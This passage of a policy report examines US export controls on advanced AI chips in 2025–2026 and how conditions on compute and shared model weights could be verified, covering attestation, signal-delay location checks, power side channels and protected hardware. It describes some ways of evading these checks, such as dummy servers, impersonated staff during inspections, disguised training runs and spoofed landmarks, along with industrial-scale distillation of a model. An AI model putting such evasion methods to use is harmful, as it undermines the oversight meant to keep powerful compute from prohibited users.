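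Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, and the security standards in January 2026. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and American allies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026.

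Nobody ever had to comply with most of it, so it doesn't show whether 120 countries would have tolerated the caps. One important part survives. The United States still claims the right to license advanced chips anywhere in the world if they depend on American technology, even if they are made in Taiwan.

### What a Chinese buyer has to accept

The January 2026 rule for China covers chips that were already on sale in the United States, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Federal Register, 2026). Besides the TPP ceiling of 21,000, it requires a chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from its memory, to be below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

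The second limit matters because a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. To produce each fragment of text, a chip must read the model's weights. At 6,500 gigabytes a second, it could read the 140-gigabyte model described earlier about 46 times a second. Without the second limit, a seller could keep the processor just under the speed limit and make the chip much better at running models by adding faster memory.

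The volume cap rises with American sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, it could ship half a million to China and Macau. The cap therefore keeps China behind the United States in any one product, but it sets no fixed limit on China's computing power. The exporter must also certify that the Chinese order will not take factory capacity away from American customers.

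Other conditions concern who uses the chips. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers and, if the buyer rents out computing power, must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer may not give military users remote access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them.

BIS can withdraw its approval of the chip-testing laboratory at any time and for any reason. The exporter must then find another before it can receive the more lenient review.

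The leniency covers only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. The rule kept the presumption of refusal for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, so the company had a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur.

When BIS (2026) announced the change, Kessler gave a commercial reason for it, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." President Trump had said in December 2025 that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds.

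Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) cites the first figures on approvals, from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. In the six months from December 2025, American companies applied to supply over 3.4 million chips to the carmaker BYD, the technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and other Chinese buyers. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. China may have received far fewer, because approved chips are not necessarily delivered.

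The Pentagon believed that some of the approved buyers had links to the Chinese army. BIS may still have followed its own rule, which excludes military users and uses, because a commercial company can have such links without counting as a military user. But this suggests that the certification is weakest for large technology companies, which serve millions of civilians and may also work for the state.

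### Deals with the Gulf states

The Gulf deals grew out of assurances from private companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft's president joined its board. American officials had worried about G42's Chinese hardware, which the company had already said it would phase out. Microsoft and G42 gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances that they would develop and use AI in a secure, trusted and responsible way.

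Microsoft's announcement described these assurances only in general terms. "Secure" presumably covers theft and diversion. "Responsible" could also cover how a model behaves, who may use it and for what purposes. If so, this would be the only arrangement in the Gulf that deals with running models safely.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies have drawn up their own compliance systems to satisfy American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion. The firm expects these systems to set the standard for other companies in the region.

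On 10 July 2026 BIS went further and dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved users in the United Arab Emirates. The list has three groups:

- government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- local subsidiaries of American technology companies.

Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, including other state-owned companies. Chips can go to a listed buyer without a licence only if everyone who uses them is also on the list. General bans, such as those on helping weapons programmes, still apply.

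The approval for the two Emirati companies ends on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" by then or BIS decides otherwise. BIS has not defined the phrase. It could mean moving their headquarters to the United States, or selling a majority of their shares to Americans, which would be a much larger concession.

BIS gave its reasons in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) and in the rule itself. As Baker McKenzie (2026) lists them, the Emirates are a Major Defense Partner of the United States, have close commercial ties with it, have committed to effective export controls, and helped it during Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Of these reasons, only the commitment to export controls concerns what might happen to the chips.

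The commercial reason involves Emirati investment in the United States, which the notice puts at over $1 trillion, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Emirates also reaffirmed a May 2025 promise to match their spending on AI data centres at home with investment in American ones. Under the same agreement, they plan a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts, starting with one.

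Critics suspect that the rule serves a private interest, because BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications that involve MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the president's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. MGX still needs a licence for each transaction, so officials could refuse one, but BIS has not publicly explained why the company deserves favourable treatment.

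The Emirati press presented the change as an upgrade. In *Major US boost for UAE*, Ata (2026) pointed out that no other Arab country has this trusted export status. Saudi Arabia, for example, still needs licences.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that exemption.

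BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the official term. The kinds of chips that need a licence have the same classification numbers as before.

The rule makes three main changes. First, it requires a licence for chips that serve remote customers from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. This requirement applies when a data centre provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP. More than 20 countries, including China and Russia, are under such an embargo. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

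The licence requirement continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence once the amount passes the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS will decide these applications case by case.

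Recommender systems, the software that shops and social media use to choose what to show each user, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. A Chinese video company can therefore still rent thousands of chips abroad to rank its clips, although the same chips could train a language model.

The second change adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting colleagues. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in all five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

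BIS also warns that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The rule therefore puts pressure on states without requiring them to sign an agreement.

The third change, which concerns manufacturing, leaves chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show a foreign factory that their product is not a controlled AI chip.

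*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS used a 2018 export control law to put these conditions into force without first asking for comments. The rule came out days after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so. Companies and foreign governments can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

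### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

The number of chips that a data centre can provide before the licence duty applies is the threshold divided by the rating of one chip, so it varies by chip.

| TPP of one chip | Calculation | First number over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second) | 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 | 751 |
| 21,000 (the January ceiling for China) | 12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571.4 | 572 |
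| 36,000 (about the rating of Nvidia's B200) | 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3 | 334 |

This is a small installation by 2026 standards. If each 16,000-TPP chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 750 of them need roughly one megawatt, a thousandth of the power for the first stage planned in Abu Dhabi.

It is also far too small to train one of the largest models. Together, 750 such chips can perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, or 3 × 10¹⁷. At that speed, it would take about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. The 49,000 chips that the rule would have allowed a middle-tier country would reach it in about two months.

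BIS wants to prevent the training and running of advanced models for companies from these countries. The threshold makes more sense for running models, because a few hundred chips can run a finished model for many users. A low threshold also makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting a large training run across many small contracts.

BIS adds up the computing power of *linked data centres*, which share resources and balance their workloads over a network, so operators cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting chips between them. Two linked sites that each provide 400 of the 16,000-TPP chips reach 12.8 million TPP and need a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and to comment on how BIS calculates the total.

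The threshold looks strict compared with the approvals for direct sales. A foreign data centre would reach the limit with 750 chips, but BIS agreed to let Chinese companies buy over a thousand times as many. Officials may prefer known, licensed buyers over unknown tenants abroad. But the two policies are hard to reconcile if the danger is the computing power itself.

### How the five countries responded

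None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly challenged the right of the United States to set these terms.

AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two Singaporean ministries jointly described the country as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies that used their links with it to evade other countries' export controls. The ministries were also talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. That sounds much like the Emirati list of approved users, which Morgan Lewis expects to become a template for other partners.

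Malaysia has the most to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in its data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021, and analysts there fear slower growth. The government told operators to comply. Three days before BIS announced the rule, the trade ministry had begun checking with customs officers whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country.

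Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her government was prepared for the rule. She did not want Thailand to become a place where American goods change hands on their way to China, and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesia was more reserved, saying it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment. The report covers Southeast Asia and does not include a reaction from Brazil.

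These statements are poor evidence that the four governments think the rule is fair. They had no part in writing it, and it treats their companies worse than American ones in their own territory. Both features have caused lasting resentment in nuclear trade. But all four governments depend on American chips for an industry they want to expand, and a public dispute could lead BIS to impose the further restrictions it has threatened. They also made their statements within days. If they object, they are more likely to do so in the comments due by January or in private talks.

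Companies were waiting too. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data centre company Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim.

### What each condition is for

The conditions serve different purposes, and some serve more than one.

| Condition | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Country caps in the Diffusion Rule | Never enforced | Preventing diversion; favouring allies |
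| Security standards for approved data centres | Never enforced | Preventing theft and diversion |
| Speed and memory limits for China | In force | Keeping a lead over China |
| Volume cap and supply guarantee for China | In force | Commerce; keeping a lead over China |
| Customer checks for China | In force | Preventing diversion and military use |
| Approved users in the Emirates | In force | Alliance |
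| Emirati investment in American data centres | Promised | Commerce |
| Licences for five more countries | In force | Preventing diversion |
| Exemption for American companies there | In force | Commerce; easier enforcement |
| Licences for remote access | In force | Preventing diversion and military use |
| Microsoft–G42 assurances | Agreed in 2024 | Preventing diversion; perhaps safe running |

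The exemption for American companies is the hardest to classify. BIS can fine or prosecute a company in the United States much more easily than one in Jakarta, which is a sound reason to subject American companies to fewer checks. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, and the administration openly wants the world to use American technology.

The terms depend heavily on whether the buyer is a rival or a partner of the United States, which treats a rival's military AI as a danger and a partner's as an advantage. An exporter to China has to certify that no army will use the chips, while the Emirati armed forces can import better ones without a licence.

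No condition in the published rules clearly concerns running models safely. In the November rule, BIS names harms including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, all of which it fears from hostile states. But if an approved Emirati company trained a powerful model, skipped the safety tests and released it as an agent that broke into other companies' systems, the company would probably not have violated any condition on its chips.

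The conditions may still make such accidents less likely, because they limit how many organisations can assemble large amounts of computing power. But this effect is incidental, and it does not apply to buyers that BIS approves.

BIS could add a safety requirement fairly easily where it already approves users by name and for a limited time. For example, G42 and Core42 have to satisfy BIS again by April 2027. The only criterion it has announced so far is whether they have become American companies, but it could also ask them then how they test their models.

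## Can conditions on computing power be checked after delivery?

Conditions on computing power can only be partly checked after delivery. A supplier can determine fairly reliably where a chip is, and less reliably who uses it. It is very hard to establish what the chip is computing without the operator's help. Most American conditions concern users, but the most advanced technology for checking compliance verifies location.

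BIS has few people for this work. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) call BIS's budget relatively small and its technology outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. They therefore favour checks that exporters or independent auditors could start within about a year. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

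| Check | What it can show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Where chips are | In use |
| Central register of chips | Where chips should be | Proposal; partial records exist |
| Signed proof from the chip | Which chip it is and what software it runs | In use on Nvidia's newest chips |
| Signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Early commercial use |
| Customer checks | Who buys or rents | In use, often shallow |
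| Audit of usage records | How much computing each customer did | Proposal; the records exist |
| Power and activity measurements | Whether a chip is training a model | Prototype |
| Permissions that expire | Nothing by itself; limits use | Proposal |

### Where the chips are

To tell whether chips are missing, an inspector first needs a list of what should be there. BIS has export filings and licence applications, but these cover past shipments, not what a data centre holds today. Only data centres approved as Validated End Users must keep an inventory for BIS and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chip serial numbers and owners. The register would be hardest to maintain after resale, because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world.

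Before a site visit, the company sends its inventory and a plan of its server racks. Inspectors compare these with BIS records, then read and photograph the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. If a company with a large stock has diverted 10% of its chips, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it has diverted only 1%, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to reach 95%.

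Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace machines already sent to China. The indictment also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should confirm who is showing them round and test whether the equipment works.

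Video inspections cost less. Fixed cameras can watch the racks, or an employee can carry a camera while an auditor gives directions. An operator could substitute AI-generated video, so the auditor makes requests nobody could have prepared for, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

A more unusual proposal is to recall chips at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a selected chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office, which would be difficult if the chip were in another country. Avellar and Grunewald think this would add little to normal maintenance, since one American computing centre already replaced about 0.45% of its chips each year because of faults, but that holds only for small samples. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year, and recalling 30 more would bring the total to about 39.

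Location checks over a network depend on *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of identity. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server verifies the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer. The chip can also sign a digital fingerprint of its software, which lets the server check whether anyone has altered the software.

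The server can then time the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signals have covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, since busy networks also cause delays.

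Using several servers at known locations, called landmarks, narrows the area further. The response time for each landmark places the chip within a circle around it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of this method on rented cloud chips, in which any claimed location outside the overlap counts as false. One of the 169 measuring points that responded gave an impossibly fast reading because its own registered location was wrong, so the landmarks' locations need checking too.

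The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at less than $1 million for new chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

Estimates of that accuracy vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which puts it at about 20 miles at best. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, gives about 50 miles. Either is enough to distinguish a data centre in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but not one in Singapore from one just across the strait in Johor.

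Signal delay also can't locate a chip stored in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip must be running and online to respond. Well-equipped smugglers might take over a landmark or make a chip appear to be elsewhere.

Researchers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025, and says it now covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that buy AI chips to rent them out) outside the United States to use the tool. It gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

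Nvidia supports attestation in the tool only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, as Voltgrid News notes. The tool therefore cannot yet give the same proof for the older H200, which BIS has been licensing for China.

### Who uses them

A chip in an approved building can still serve a prohibited customer, because people in other countries can use it over the internet. Suppliers therefore have to check their customers, as banks do.

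In a thorough check, the seller first collects the customer's registration, owners, directors, intended use and data-centre addresses. The seller then compares the names with American sanctions and export lists and looks for anything suspicious, such as an order far too large for the customer's business. Under BIS guidance, sellers may not avoid awkward answers by telling staff to discourage questions about use. Avellar and Grunewald report that most checks today involve little more than collecting documents. They want sellers to make deeper checks on risky sales, and auditors to confirm that this happens.

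Ownership is a common weak point. For years, the American ban on selling to companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, did not automatically cover their subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the ban to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, but that November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China. A seller who checked only for the buyer's name on the list could therefore approve a listed company's subsidiary without violating that ban. Checking the buyer's owners would have revealed the connection, unless the listed company had hidden it behind a chain of shell companies.

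The November 2026 rule makes the same question urgent for cloud companies, because whether they need a licence depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Nvidia has added its own demands. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that neoclouds must name their customers, and say how much capacity each needs, before Nvidia allocates them any chips. Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider could meet that target and still earn nearly half its revenue from Chinese customers.

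Buyers will usually answer a manufacturer's questions because they want its next shipment, an advantage BIS lacks. But the manufacturer also profits from each sale, which is a good reason to have someone else check its work.

### What they compute

Cloud providers already keep records that could reveal a large training run. They log how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for them. An auditor could estimate the total computation as follows:

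operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds × number of chips

If a customer rents 5,000 chips for 90 days, and each runs at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶. The customer could pass the threshold by renting the same amount from each of seven providers, and no single provider's records would show it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, much as banks do to detect fraud.

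Billing records show how much computing a customer did, but not what kind. Two research teams have tried to tell training from *inference*, which is the use of a finished model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power and temperature, so their method did not slow the chips. They tested it on 93 training tasks, 59 of them disguised, 40 inference tasks, and 19 tasks unrelated to AI. But the operator's own software reports the readings and could send false ones.

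Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not used to develop it. Training stood out because the chip regularly pauses its main calculations to update the model's weights, which changes its power use. Some disguised training escaped detection in both studies, but the disguises slowed the training.

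An earlier review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concluded that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The two findings are compatible because the review covered the steady power demand of large training runs, while Gargiulo and Kulp measured one chip's current ten million times a second. Their method needs a probe that the inspector controls, and probably a permanent presence on site. Nobody has shown that it works across a data centre with thousands of chips.

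These methods could help enforce a limit on training. They would help much less in enforcing the conditions now in force, which mainly prohibit military use and weapons work. A chip training a model to plan air strikes may draw power much like one training a model to plan deliveries. An inspector would need to examine the data or the model itself to tell them apart, and a company would be very reluctant to allow that. For now, the practical check is whether a customer's business fits its declared use, and a front company can pass that check.

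### Permissions that expire

A chip could also be designed to need a license that its owner must regularly renew. Under *offline licensing*, a signed file would allow the chip a certain amount of computation, after which it would shut down or slow down until the license was renewed. Renewal could depend on passing an inspection.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining such licences with a worldwide chip register, built-in limits on computation, and remote or automatic shut-off for large clusters. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs anywhere, but acknowledge that the hardware changes are not ready.

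Buyers fear expiring permissions because these permissions would give a chip supplier the kind of continuing influence that a reactor supplier has by supplying fuel.

### How many chips go astray

Nobody knows how many chips have reached forbidden users. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. In 2025 it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That is enough to show that smuggling is a serious problem, but the range is too wide to show whether it is growing or whether a new check has reduced it.

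Criminal cases give firmer numbers for small parts of the trade. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, a common number, that would be about 7,300 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

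The largest public dispute concerns the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. According to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments, quoted in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing signs of possible chip diversion. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

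Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has announced an audit of its restricted chips.

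The official accounts do not give the number of missing chips, if any, or what the inspectors found in June 2025. The process was slow, taking about two years from the start of the investigation to the blacklisting. With a current register, inspectors could at least have known on the day of the visit how many chips to look for.

### Chips compared with plutonium

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Measurements of plutonium always carry some error, but the chips in a data centre can be counted individually by serial number. Only a few companies design and make the most advanced chips, so a register of them could begin at the factory.

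Past use is easier to detect at a nuclear site than on a chip. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment is gone. A chip, like the supercomputers exported earlier, shows no sign of its past work. Its operator can also switch it to another task in minutes, while converting a nuclear plant from civilian to weapons work usually takes much longer and may leave traces.

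With enough chips, a very large training run may last only a couple of months, so an inspector who visits once a year could easily miss it, even if every chip is still in its rack. Only continuous records or measurements would reveal the run, and they require far more trust or intrusion than a visit.

### What recipients object to

One objection is that these checks could expose confidential information. A register combined with regular location checks would show the United States where other countries' data centres are, including those that serve their governments. Usage records could reveal a company's research plans to a foreign competitor or intelligence service.

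Better hardware could reduce this problem when checking a chip's location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a chip measure its own distance from a landmark and then prove only that it is in a permitted area. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that similar equipment in a tamper-proof case might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. No comparable solution is ready for showing what a chip computes without exposing the work.

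Buyers also fear remote shut-off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had a back door. Nvidia says its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Measuring a signal's delay requires none of these. But a buyer still has to trust whoever writes the chip's software, because a later update could add new functions. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can read its code, but they must also trust the software inside the chip.

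The complaint about dependence is the hardest to answer. If a foreign government can stop a country's chips from working, it can demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety. A promise not to do this is less reliable after a change of government. Buyers already depend on American companies for new chips and repairs, as supporters can point out, but a buyer cut off today can still use the chips it has.

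Honest companies also complain of delay. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, worried about "vilifying an entire region" in an interview for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). His customers had already passed screening and now faced another round. But he was willing to use Nvidia's tool if it helped them get chips approved, which suggests that buyers might accept more checking in return for faster licences.

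Checks that both sides run should be easier to accept, as they were for Argentina and Brazil. The supplier and recipient states could each operate some of the landmarks, hold a copy of the register and send an inspector on every visit. The Megaspeed inspection was joint in this sense, but cooperation on the case has been uneven. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had received only limited American help with its own investigation (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

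A third party could also do the checking. The auditors that Avellar and Grunewald propose would need accreditation from BIS, so a foreign government might see them as, in effect, American inspectors. An international body would be more neutral, but none inspects chips. The Emirati company G42 is developing its own system to make the use of computing power more transparent. This gives a recipient more control but requires the supplier to trust a company that buys the chips.

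### The bills in Congress

Congress is close to making some of these checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to impose location checks on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. As drafted, the bill would allow inspections, company declarations or signal-delay checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's declaration is much easier to falsify than a signal-delay check, which times the chip's response. Inspections would suit data centres without an internet connection.

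The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia's announcement about neoclouds weakens the association's objection, at least for the newest chips.

The CAIS Action Fund says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nothing in the bill may be read as requiring one. Under that clause alone, a manufacturer could still add a kill switch, and a later law could require one.

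On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to chips abroad. The third, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package.

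## Can conditions govern shared model weights?

Conditions can govern a shared AI model only while the supplier keeps some control over its weights. If a government rents access to the model, the supplier can cut it off within minutes, but a government with an ordinary copy of the weights can keep using the model even after breaking every term it agreed to.

Conditions on shared model weights are hard to enforce, mainly because a copy costs almost nothing, works without its supplier and can't be recalled. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the US Diffusion Rule, warns that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could have the model's full abilities permanently, and that after a single diversion it would be difficult to stop the file from spreading further.

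### Five ways to share a model

How much a supplier can enforce depends mostly on how it shares the model. The table starts with the method that leaves the supplier the most control.

| Way of sharing | What the supplier can enforce | What the recipient can do alone | If the recipient breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Who uses the model, how much and for what | Very little | The supplier closes the account |
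| Supplier-run model in the recipient's data centre | The same, as long as the supplier runs it | Keep its data in the country | The supplier ends the service, but the host could seize the machines |
| Weights locked to protected hardware | Number of copies, software, expiry date | Run the model until the permission expires | The permission lapses, unless someone has extracted the weights |
| Licensed weights | Little, and only through a court | Run and alter the model | A lawsuit, and no next version |
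| Open weights | Nothing after release | Run, alter and pass on the model | Nothing |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a provider hosting a model can detect and stop misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, choose its users and withdraw the model. If someone uses a tax office's account to ask for help breaking into foreign networks, the provider can block the requests that day. But to catch such requests, the provider has to screen what the tax office sends, which many governments would dislike. The provider can also change or retire the model whenever it likes.

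The supplier's own government may also interfere. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people who said the administration had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approval for private companies' releases. If the two people are right, a foreign customer's access now depends on officials in Washington as well as on its contract.

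Even hosted access transfers some of the technology. In *distillation*, a customer collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Anthropic that others had tried this on its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's countermeasures included preventing users from altering conversation history. An imitation is usually worse than the original, but the supplier can't recall it.

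A supplier can also install its model in the recipient's country and keep running it there, so the recipient's data stays under local law. BIS (2025) accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and it wrote an exception for this purpose. The exception let companies from the United States and 18 allies store even the largest closed models in most countries, provided the building met BIS's security standards.

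The risk is that the host government seizes the machines during a dispute. The Arms Control Association raised the same worry about an American-run enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. Unlike a seized plant, readable weights taken from a seized server can be copied as many times as the government wants.

### Locking the weights to a chip

Protected hardware is meant to let a recipient run a model without being able to read its weights. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The supplier sends the weights in encrypted form and releases the key only after attestation, a check that the chip is genuine and runs the approved software. The weights are then readable only inside the protected area, where the approved software can count requests, filter them or block further training.

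The recipient does not need a constant connection if the chip runs on an expiring licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that someone could deliver the renewal by hand to a military site with no internet link. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, also describes a prototype that stops users from cloning a protected program, so a supplier could enforce a licence for a single copy. The recipient gains privacy and can work without the supplier from day to day, but the supplier decides whether to renew the licence.

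This works today mainly for small models, because most such systems protect the central processor and not the AI chip. Gomes cites tests in which a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights produced about 26 word fragments a second inside a protected central processor. AI chips were on average 12 times as fast as central processors in the same tests. If speed falls in proportion to size, a model with 70 billion weights would produce about one fragment every two seconds there, which is far too slow for most work. Nvidia is extending the protection to its AI chips, but another study that Gomes cites found that data still passed unencrypted between the two kinds of processor.

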